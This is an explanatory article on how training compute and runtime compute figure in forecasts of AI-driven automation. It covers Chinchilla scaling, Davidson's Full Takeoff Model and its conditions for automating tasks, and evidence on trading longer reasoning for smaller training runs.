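# Training compute and runtime compute in models of AI takeoff and automation

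## What are training compute and runtime compute?

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and training compute is the total computation that goes into producing the trained model. They then run the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work. Runtime compute is the computation this takes, and it is usually called inference compute in technical writing.

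The distinction matters to people who forecast when AI will be able to do most human work. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and forecast when a training run of that size would become affordable. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the compute needed to run the AI. In its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, AI automates a task only once there is enough compute both to train an AI that can do the task and to run it in place of the people doing it.

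### Totals and rates

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s roughly as distance relates to speed. The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.

According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H800, a chip for AI work, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip would need about 16,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 chips would need about two months. Chips run well below peak speed in real training runs. Epoch AI assumes they reach 15 to 35 percent of it during the main part of training, at which rate 100,000 chips would need about five to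 thirteen months.

Training compute is a one-off total. A developer trains a model once, over weeks or months, and can then copy and use the resulting file of numbers indefinitely. Running the model takes compute for as long as it is in use, so runtime compute is naturally measured as a rate, the FLOP/s used to serve users at a given moment. Multiplying that rate by time gives a total that can be compared with training compute. Lee (2025) did this calculation for the largest data center of late 2025 in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, where "more than 20" refers to one month of operation.

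The same chips can usually both train and run models, so developers can choose how to divide them between the two. Google used a single chip design for both for years before announcing separate designs in April 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and Google's Amin Vahdat notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both new designs can run various workloads. Running a model tends to leave more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than training does, and runtime performance can improve much more than the increase in FLOP/s would imply (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). FLOP/s is therefore a rough guide to how much work a stock of chips can do.

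Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to running models for users. The research half also includes experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than for the final training run. Experiment compute made up most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

### How model size links the two

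A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Running a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

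Training costs more per token. After the forward pass, which produces a prediction, comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward one, which adds 4N and brings the total to 6N. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens of data:

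Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Runtime compute per token ≈ 2 × N

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over three orders of magnitude less than Grok 4's. Generating each token took about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

How much training compute rises with model size depends on how much more data a larger model should get. Kaplan and colleagues thought it should get only a little more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to check this, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla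 did better on nearly every test. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have since replicated the finding on data.

Under this rule, a model ten times larger trains on ten times as many tokens, and each token takes ten times as much compute. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of 100, while the compute needed to generate each token at runtime rises by only a factor of 10. The table gives the projections of Hoffmann and colleagues for several model sizes, with runtime compute from the formula above in the last column.

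| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Runtime compute per token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |

The factor of 100 rests on an empirical result about how much training data larger models need. If the earlier estimate by Kaplan and colleagues had been right, a model ten times larger would have needed only about 23 times the training compute.

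Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately go far above that ratio because a small model with extra training is cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) minimizes the sum of expected training and runtime costs. By this method, Chinchilla's ratio is about right only if the model will process far fewer tokens in use than it did in training.

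Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so N in these formulas should be the number of active parameters, as in *Hugging Carbon* (2026). The formulas also leave out most of the compute used for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. It was small enough to ignore in the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues, which used texts of about 1,000 tokens. For a network as wide as Chinchilla, their formula implies that attention doubles the compute per token once the text reaches about 98,000 tokens.

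Dividing one formula by the other shows that training on D tokens takes as much compute as generating 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. This matters for forecasts of automation because a developer can use its training chips to run the finished model. In the time that training took, those chips could generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If Chinchilla's training had taken 100 days, the same chips could generate 4.2 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or nearly 500,000 per second. Cotra estimates that matching the speed at which people speak, read and write takes a few tokens per second. At five per second, the chips could run almost 100,000 copies around the clock. The true number would be lower, since chips run models less efficiently than they train them, but a developer with enough chips to train a large model also has enough to run a great many copies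 of it.

Cotra's own forecast worked from runtime compute to model size, rather than the reverse. It started with the compute a transformative model might run on, about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed work, and used that to estimate the parameter count, then the training data and total training compute. The report used runtime compute to estimate the size of the training run, but not to limit how many AIs could be deployed.

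### Effective compute

Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson applies the multiplier to running models as well, so better software also lets the same chips run more AIs.

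Because the two factors multiply, effective compute can grow much faster than the stock of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on these forecasts, cites estimates that the physical compute in leading training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, or about 10.7-fold combined. Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold for the two together, and most of their underestimate was in algorithms.

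Physical FLOP alone can thus be a poor guide to how capable a model is. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as putting most of its frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most a fifth of Grok 4's total. A reply narrows the claim to most of the Claude models released in 2026. On that reading, Anthropic's strongest models could have come from larger runs.

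### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

The training described so far is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterward. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem, and each attempt is called a rollout. An automatic checker or another model scores the rollout, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating rollouts means running the model, often many times on the same task, so a large part of reinforcement learning consists of the same forward passes used to serve users. That computation still counts as training compute because it goes into producing the trained model.

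Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The formula for running a model gives the cost per token, and what a user or an employer cares about is the cost per task:

Runtime compute per task ≈ 2 × N × tokens written

An ordinary chatbot answer uses relatively few tokens, so model size accounts for most of the difference in runtime compute between models. Reasoning models use many more tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, and at least fifty times that if it first produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A model with fifty times the parameters could write the short answer with about the same runtime compute as the smaller model uses for the long one, but under the Chinchilla rule it would have taken 2,500 times as much compute to train as the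 smaller model. If the smaller model did the task as well with its 50,000 tokens of reasoning, a developer could avoid most of that training compute. How often that happens is an empirical question.

Long reasoning also reduces how much work the copies can do. The 100,000 copies in the example above all write at the same speed, but if each needs fifty times as many tokens to finish a job, together they do the work of 2,000. It therefore helps to count AI workers instead of copies, where one AI worker is the amount of AI output equal to one human worker's output, however many copies produce it.

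*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift in the industry from scaling up pre-training to scaling up the compute that runs models, either when customers use them or inside a longer training process. Davidson's model, which predates that shift, assumes that a large enough training run gives AI an ability and that runtime compute then determines how many AI workers have it. Does this split still hold, now that a model can do better by writing out longer reasoning and training consists partly of running the model? Does moving compute between training and runtime speed up automation or delay it? A bigger training run may produce a capable model earlier, but it ties up chips that could have been running workers, including workers who do AI research. Longer reasoning may bring the same ability without the bigger run, but each chip would then run fewer workers.

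## How does Davidson's 2023 model use the two kinds of compute?

The Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy in small time steps. At each step it calculates the largest training run the world can do, the share of tasks that AI can perform as a result, and the effect of those AIs on research and production. Faster research and a richer economy then make a larger training run possible at the next step. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built an online "playground" where anyone can change the assumptions and see new results, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

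Davidson uses the model mainly to estimate the length of takeoff, which is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's decision about what to repair counts as one. Each task's weight is its share of what people earned in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganization. This definition of takeoff is based on what AI could do, and actual use may lag behind.

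### From one training run to a larger one

The size of the largest training run is the money spent on its compute, multiplied by the compute a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. It is measured in effective compute, with 2020 algorithms as the baseline.

The simulation compares this amount with each task's training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform the task. In Davidson's central case, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough to train AI that can perform every cognitive task. Davidson starts from Cotra's median of about 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI and adds one order of magnitude because performing every task is more demanding.

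In the central case, training AI that can perform 20 percent of tasks takes 10³² FLOP, four OOMs less than training AI that can perform all of them. This difference is the effective FLOP gap. Davidson thinks a gap of one to eight OOMs is plausible, and the evidence is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two improvements of that size would take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five OOMs. Data on brain size and IQ suggest a gap nearer two OOMs, but using them this way means treating ability as a single scale. AI is often much better at some tasks than at others, so it may automate the easy ones long before the hard ones. But firms may get little use out of an AI until it can do nearly all of a job, which would make the gap smaller.

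The simulation derives the requirements for all other tasks from the size of the gap. Each extra OOM of training compute unlocks more tasks than the one before, and the distance from about 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent is half the distance from 20 percent to 100. In the central case, AI can therefore perform about 1 percent of tasks after a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. Davidson would have guessed that the first distance is at least as large as the second, but with a wide gap, that would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already perform far more than 1 percent of tasks, and AI companies' revenues were much too small for that.

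A side effect of this rule is that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks causes the easiest ones to be automated sooner. Suppose a user of the playground raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20 percent of tasks at 10³². The gap between the two is then seven OOMs. The rule places the requirement for the first 1 percent of tasks half that gap, or 3.5 OOMs, below the requirement for 20 percent, so it falls from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

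Once the simulation calculates which tasks AI can perform, it assigns AI to three sectors: goods and services, computer hardware research, and AI software research. Output in each sector depends on capital, human labor, effective compute and the level of automation, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The world devotes growing shares of its compute to the largest training run and to AI workers in the two research sectors. The rest of the compute for AI workers goes to goods and services.

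These shares grow much faster after what Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors and governments realize how valuable advanced AI would be. In the simulation this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's chips in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. The share of the world's compute that runs AIs for software research also climbs quickly. Davidson puts this share at about 10 percent in the full report and gives a cap of about 20 percent in the summary. This twofold difference matters little because the model's main inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

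Research then improves both hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Both returns shrink as technology approaches physical limits. Better software helps immediately because it runs on existing chips, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. At the next time step, the largest training run is bigger, AI can perform more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

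### The two conditions for automating a task

In the model, AI automates a task when two conditions hold:

1. Someone has done a training run that meets the task's training requirement.
2. There is enough runtime compute for AI to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson says AI can "perform" a task when there is enough compute to train it to do the task, and can "automate" the task when there is also enough compute to run it in place of human workers. If AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world has enough compute to run only one copy, the AI can replace very few people.

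The second condition depends on output. In Davidson's example, people write a billion emails a day, so AI must write more than a billion equally good emails a day to replace them. When AI output is a little above that level, it becomes profitable for everyone who writes emails to do something else instead. If they switch to writing code, AI will then need to produce more code to replace everyone who writes it. Automating one task can therefore raise the runtime compute needed to automate the next.

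Tasks are automated as soon as both conditions hold. The simulation leaves out regulation, resistance from employees and the time firms take to reorganize. It also assumes that people whose tasks are automated move immediately to the remaining tasks. The training requirement is a strict threshold, so extra runtime compute cannot make up for a training run that is slightly too small unless the model includes an optional trade-off between the two.

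### How much runtime compute an AI worker needs

Davidson gives three different figures for the runtime compute that the hardest tasks require, all assuming 2020 algorithms. The figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in the summary, 10¹⁷ in the full report, and about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ in the playground. They seem to differ because one includes the advantages an AI would have over a person and another leaves them out.

The full report starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and treats these advantages as separate one-time gains. People work about eight hours a day and an AI can work all 24, so the gain is a factor of 3. Davidson multiplies this by 2 for better motivation, which gives an AI that produces goods and services a total gain of 6. For research, Davidson multiplies by another 10 for speed of thought, which makes 60. The reasoning is that one researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast achieves more than 1,000 researchers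 working side by side, because the 1,000 duplicate some of each other's work.

Dividing 10¹⁷ by 6 gives 1.67 × 10¹⁶, which matches the playground's figure, so the playground most likely includes the gain for goods and services in the runtime requirement. The summary's 10¹⁶ may be the same number rounded. For research, dividing by 60 gives a requirement of 1.67 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per AI worker.

Easier tasks have lower runtime requirements. In the full report, the requirement before any one-time gains is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 20 percent of tasks and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the hardest, a range of two OOMs, compared with four for training.

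The first of Davidson's two reasons for this is the Chinchilla rule, under which training compute rises faster than runtime compute as models get larger. If model size were the only difference between easy and hard tasks, a training gap of four orders of magnitude would correspond to a runtime gap of two.

The second reason is horizon length, a term from Cotra's report for how much data a model must process before a developer can tell whether a small change helped or hurt. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that learns to run a long project may have to work for weeks or months before anyone knows how well it did. Longer horizons increase the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. If longer horizons accounted for two of the four OOMs in the training gap, model size would account for the other two, and runtime requirements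 would differ by only one OOM.

### How AI workers speed up research

Davidson explains the effect of automation on software research with a simplified equation:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

In this equation, I is the total input to software research in a year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AIs that do software research, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The equation leaves out a constant that converts compute into work. Research input depends only on the number of human researchers when f is 0 and only on compute when f is 1.

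Between no automation and full automation, extra compute raises research input more as AI automates more of the tasks. Suppose C rises by a factor of 100 while the number of human researchers stays the same. Research input then rises by a factor of about 3 if AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, 10 if it has automated half, and 100 if it has automated them all.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of when AI becomes the main driver of software research. AI's contribution to the growth of research input is f times the growth rate of C. Davidson assumes that effective compute grows roughly 100 percent a year, and that human research effort grows 25 percent a year after wake-up. AI's contribution therefore reaches 25 percent a year once AI has automated about a quarter of the tasks. Davidson suggests that about 35 percent is more realistic, because the remaining human tasks hold research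 back.

Better software raises research input in two ways, and each forms a feedback loop:

- Better AI workers: more efficient software increases the effective compute of the largest training run. AI can then perform more tasks, so f rises, research speeds up and software improves again.
- More AI workers: more efficient software lets the same chips run more AIs on the tasks that AI has already automated. C rises, research speeds up and software improves again.

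The first loop works through training compute and the second through runtime compute. Better hardware and a larger economy set off the same two loops, but more slowly, because new chips take time to make and some work depends on equipment that AI cannot replace. Davidson puts the share of such work at about 30 percent in hardware research and 50 percent in the economy as a whole.

The simplified equation overstates the strength of the second loop. With half of the tasks automated, it allows research to speed up without limit as long as compute keeps growing. The full simulation uses a different production function, in which plentiful work on some tasks cannot fully make up for scarce work on others. Under Davidson's best guess for the economy, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half, but raises it at most eightfold, however many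 AI workers there are. More generally, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)³, and Davidson applies the same logic to research. Once research is close to the upper limit, further speed comes mostly from automating more tasks, which requires a larger training run. Software research is also limited by the physical compute available for experiments.

Once AI has automated every research task, f cannot rise further and only the second loop remains. Software progress then keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if each doubling of past research more than doubles efficiency. Davidson's current estimate is 1.25 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of one, and the returns may have fallen below that threshold by the time AI reaches this stage.

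### Results

With Davidson's best guess for every parameter, takeoff lasts about five years. Without AI automation it would last about 12 years, so the feedback loops make takeoff roughly 2.5 times as fast.

Because most of the parameters are uncertain, the main results come from 10,000 simulations that draw their values at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff is 2.9 years, and the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. The median takeoff is shorter than in the best-guess case partly because Davidson discards combinations of values that imply AI could already do more than 1 percent of the economy's tasks, which lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs. Another reason is that in many simulations research is easier to automate than other work.

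| Length of takeoff in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a median training requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's overall judgment | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's overall judgment allows for factors the simulation leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deployment. The published figures vary a little. Davidson's text gives the 90th percentile as 11 years instead of 12.5, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years, probably from a different set of simulations.

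Takeoff is faster when the training requirement is lower, partly because the FLOP gap then has to be smaller. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the model, Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year, assuming a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP.

Many of the shortest takeoffs in the simulations happen because the world quickly moves chips into training. Davidson estimates that the largest training run in 2022 could have been 1,000 to 10,000 times larger if it had used as much of the world's compute as was practical, and that by 2030 this factor would be 10 to 100. If the FLOP gap is only two orders of magnitude, one developer could cross most or all of it by buying most of a leading chip company's output for a year. Counterintuitively, larger training runs now, while AI is less capable, would leave less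 room for a sudden jump later.

The runtime requirement affects the results much less than the training requirement does. Davidson lists the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, starting with the training requirement and the FLOP gap, and the runtime requirement is not among them.

### Why runtime compute rarely limits automation

The runtime requirement matters so little because the chips from a very large training run can run a huge number of AIs afterward. Dividing the size of the run by its duration gives the speed of the chips in effective FLOP/s. Dividing that speed by the runtime requirement gives the number of AI workers:

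AI workers = training FLOP / (training time in seconds × runtime requirement)

In the central case, a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP lasts about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, and each AI worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The chips used for training can then run 10³⁶ / (10⁷ × 10¹⁶) = 10¹³ AI workers, or more than 1,000 for every person on Earth. The choice between Davidson's three runtime figures hardly matters here, because the playground's figure still gives 6 trillion workers and the full report's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives one trillion before the one-time gains.

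According to a commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute, at the model's default settings, than running it for a human work year of 250 eight-hour days.

Davidson's second example is more cautious. The training run is only 10³² FLOP, and the developer uses 10 percent of the chips for software research afterward. This gives 0.1 × 10³² / (10⁷ × 10¹⁶) = 10⁸, or 100 million AI researchers. Davidson roughly estimates that 20,000 skilled people worked on AI software at the time. Software efficiency was doubling about every two years, so a doubling took about 40,000 years of human research. Davidson assumes a doubling will take 100 times as much research by the time AI can do every task, because the easier discoveries will already have been made. That is 4 million researcher-years,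 which 100 million AI researchers would finish in about two weeks. Davidson's own figure is about a month. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for experiments.

The figure of 10 trillion workers depends heavily on the assumption that training needs long horizons. If an AI worker uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and processes five tokens per second, the formula for running a model implies about 10¹⁵ parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training that model would take about 10³² FLOP. The central case assumes 10,000 times as much. The extra training doesn't increase the compute each worker uses, so it raises the number of workers the training chips could run by the same factor. If long horizons are unnecessary, those chips could run about one billion workers instead of 10 trillion.

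Runtime compute is usually sufficient earlier in takeoff as well, because easier tasks require less of it. Chips that have just completed a run of 10³² FLOP can run 10 billion AI workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. That is more than enough, since AI needs to replace only a fifth of the world's cognitive work at that point. If the easy tasks needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, like the hardest ones, the same chips could run only 100 million workers. That would be too few to replace a fifth of several billion people, unless the one-time gains or other chips made up the difference.

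Runtime compute becomes a limit when the training requirement is low, because a smaller training run needs fewer chips. The table applies the formula to several training requirements, with a training time of 10⁷ seconds and a runtime requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s throughout.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | AI workers on all the training chips | AI workers on 10 percent of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
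| 10³² | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10 million | 1 million |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The economy as a whole reaches the limit first because it employs billions of people. Software research employs so few that it reaches the limit only near the bottom of the table, where 10,000 AI researchers would be fewer than the 20,000 people in Davidson's estimate. Davidson writes that below about 10²⁸ FLOP there may be too few AI workers to speed up research much. In the full report, he tentatively puts the threshold for hardware research at about 10³¹ FLOP. The simulation starts with 1.6 million software researchers, which Davidson acknowledges is 10 to 100 times too many. This makes the second condition harder to meet than it should be, but training compute is still nearly always what limits automation.

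The limit is less severe than it appears in the table, for two reasons. First, the world has more chips than the largest training run uses. Davidson's example of a realistic maximum is a run that uses 30 percent of the world's compute for four months, so the world's total would be more than three times what the run uses. Second, a lower training requirement may come with a smaller model. If the whole drop from 10³⁶ to 10³² FLOP came from model size, the runtime requirement would fall by a factor of 100 under the Chinchilla rule, and the training chips could run 100 billion workers instead of one billion.

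These adjustments matter more now than they did in 2023. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later update of the model, lowers the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP because AI can already do useful work on some AI research tasks. With the lower requirement and faster growth in effective compute, the model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of around 2040. Most of the surplus runtime compute that made the second condition so easy to meet also disappears.

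### One software multiplier for both uses

The calculation of AI workers also uses a single multiplier for software progress, so it assumes that better software helps training and running equally. In footnote 133 of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that the two could improve at different rates, for example if a new algorithm reduced the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it.

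The difference could be large. Suppose that by the time of the 10³⁶ FLOP run, software has become 1,000 times as efficient for training but only 10 times as efficient for running AI. The run then takes 10³³ physical FLOP. When the same chips are used to run the AI, they provide only a hundredth of the effective compute they have in Davidson's model, so they can run 100 billion workers instead of 10 trillion. In Davidson's second example, the same mismatch would reduce the 100 million AI researchers to one million.

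## How far can longer thinking replace a larger training run?

A model that is not quite good enough for a task can often succeed if it has longer to think. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has an option to include this training-runtime trade-off. The option's effect on the results depends partly on the exchange rate, which is the factor by which runtime compute must rise to make up for a given cut in training compute. It also depends on how far the trade can go before more thinking stops helping.

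In one of Davidson's two examples, 100 times as much thinking time makes up for a training run that is 10 times too small, while in the other, 100 times as much runtime compute makes up for a run that is 100 times too small. Davidson guesses that using more runtime compute could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

### Ways to spend runtime compute

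The simplest way to use more runtime compute is to let the model reason for longer. A model that writes more steps can break a problem into parts, notice a mistake and start again. On many tests, making the reasoning ten times longer raises the score by a roughly constant number of points, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

A model that keeps thinking eventually stops producing new answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit multiple answers. In one version of the experiment, the models received no feedback on whether their answers were right. On four of the five main tests, more than 90 percent of these attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, not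 because it reached the token limit.

A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of being right, 100 attempts include a right answer 63 percent of the time, 200 attempts 87 percent and 300 attempts 95 percent. The third hundred adds much less than the first. In practice, extra attempts usually add even less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

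A right answer among 300 is of little use unless something can pick it out. Software tests can do this for code and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics, so many attempts help most in fields like these. Elsewhere, a developer can pick the most common answer, which works even if only 30 percent of attempts are right, as long as no wrong answer is more common. But if 35 percent of attempts share the same mistake, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. A developer can also train a second model to check the answers. It can find a right answer that is rare, but given enough attempts, it will accept a wrong answer.

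Tree search checks partial solutions instead of finished ones. The system tries several next steps, estimates how promising each one is and concentrates on the best. This can save a lot of compute on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, and the model needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a checker could tell after each step whether that step was right, the model would need two tries per step on average, or 40 steps in total, the same amount of work as two complete attempts.

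Few tasks have such a good checker. With a weaker one, the search has to go further ahead, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. In the board game Hex, an empty nine-by-nine board allows 81 first moves, 6,480 sequences of two moves and 511,920 sequences of three.

Developers can also run teams of agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a command line. The agents can divide a problem, work on its parts at the same time and check each other's results. Each extra agent tends to add less than the one before, because some parts of the problem have to wait for others and because agents duplicate each other's work, as human researchers do.

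### Early measurements

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of tree search. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other. Some of the snapshots then played with search trees ranging from 1 to 512 positions. On the nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the runtime compute.

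The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the factors multiply. Offsetting a hundredfold cut in training compute takes about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much runtime compute. However, the experiment covers a limited range. Searching the largest tree takes about 2.7 OOMs more compute than evaluating a single position, which at Jones's rate makes up for about 2.3 OOMs of training compute. Each network's rating also leveled off as its search tree grew.

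Jones was surprised that runtime compute could replace training compute so easily, and suggested that this is because thinking during a game only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

The mathematics result that Davidson cites gives a more favorable rate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI gave versions of GPT-3 extra training on a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They estimated that a model giving one answer per problem would need 10¹⁶ parameters, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of them. They then trained a second model to predict whether a solution was right. Generating 100 solutions per problem and returning the one this checker rated highest improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

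Comparing this with Jones's result requires converting the gain in model size into training compute. OpenAI trained the different sizes of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so a version 30 times larger took 30 times the training compute. This is a fairer comparison than the factor of 900 that the Chinchilla rule would suggest, because that rule assumes the larger model also gets 30 times the data, and a model with that much data would have done better than the one OpenAI tested.

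The smaller model writes 100 solutions and a checker of the same size reads them all, which takes about 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the smaller model. A single answer from the larger model takes 30 times as much compute as one from the smaller model. In this experiment, using about seven times as much runtime compute as the larger model therefore replaced a 30-fold increase in training compute.

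Conditions were unusually good for this method because each problem has one numerical answer, which made it easy to label solutions as right or wrong and train the checker on them. The checker did not help when it was trained on too few problems. Even with the full training set, results improved only up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger batch is more likely to include a wrong solution that the checker rates highly.

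*Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, surveys five techniques for substituting one kind of compute for the other, including tree search, repeated attempts, chains of reasoning and training a small model for longer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude (OOM) of one kind of compute in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than one OOM in the other. For example, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that repeated attempts could match DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode with one OOM less training compute and 1.5 OOMs more runtime compute.

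Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save two or three OOMs of training compute at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They estimated that six more OOMs of runtime compute could replace three OOMs of training compute on tasks where answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this, though they mentioned hacking and chip design as possible examples.

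Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate that ten times the runtime compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. At that rate, making up for a tenfold cut in pre-training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much runtime compute.

### Evidence from reasoning models

These measurements all predate models trained to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups recent models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group needed to reach the same score. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000 tokens and those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 OOMs,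 but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 OOMs, which is very close to Jones's rate for Hex.

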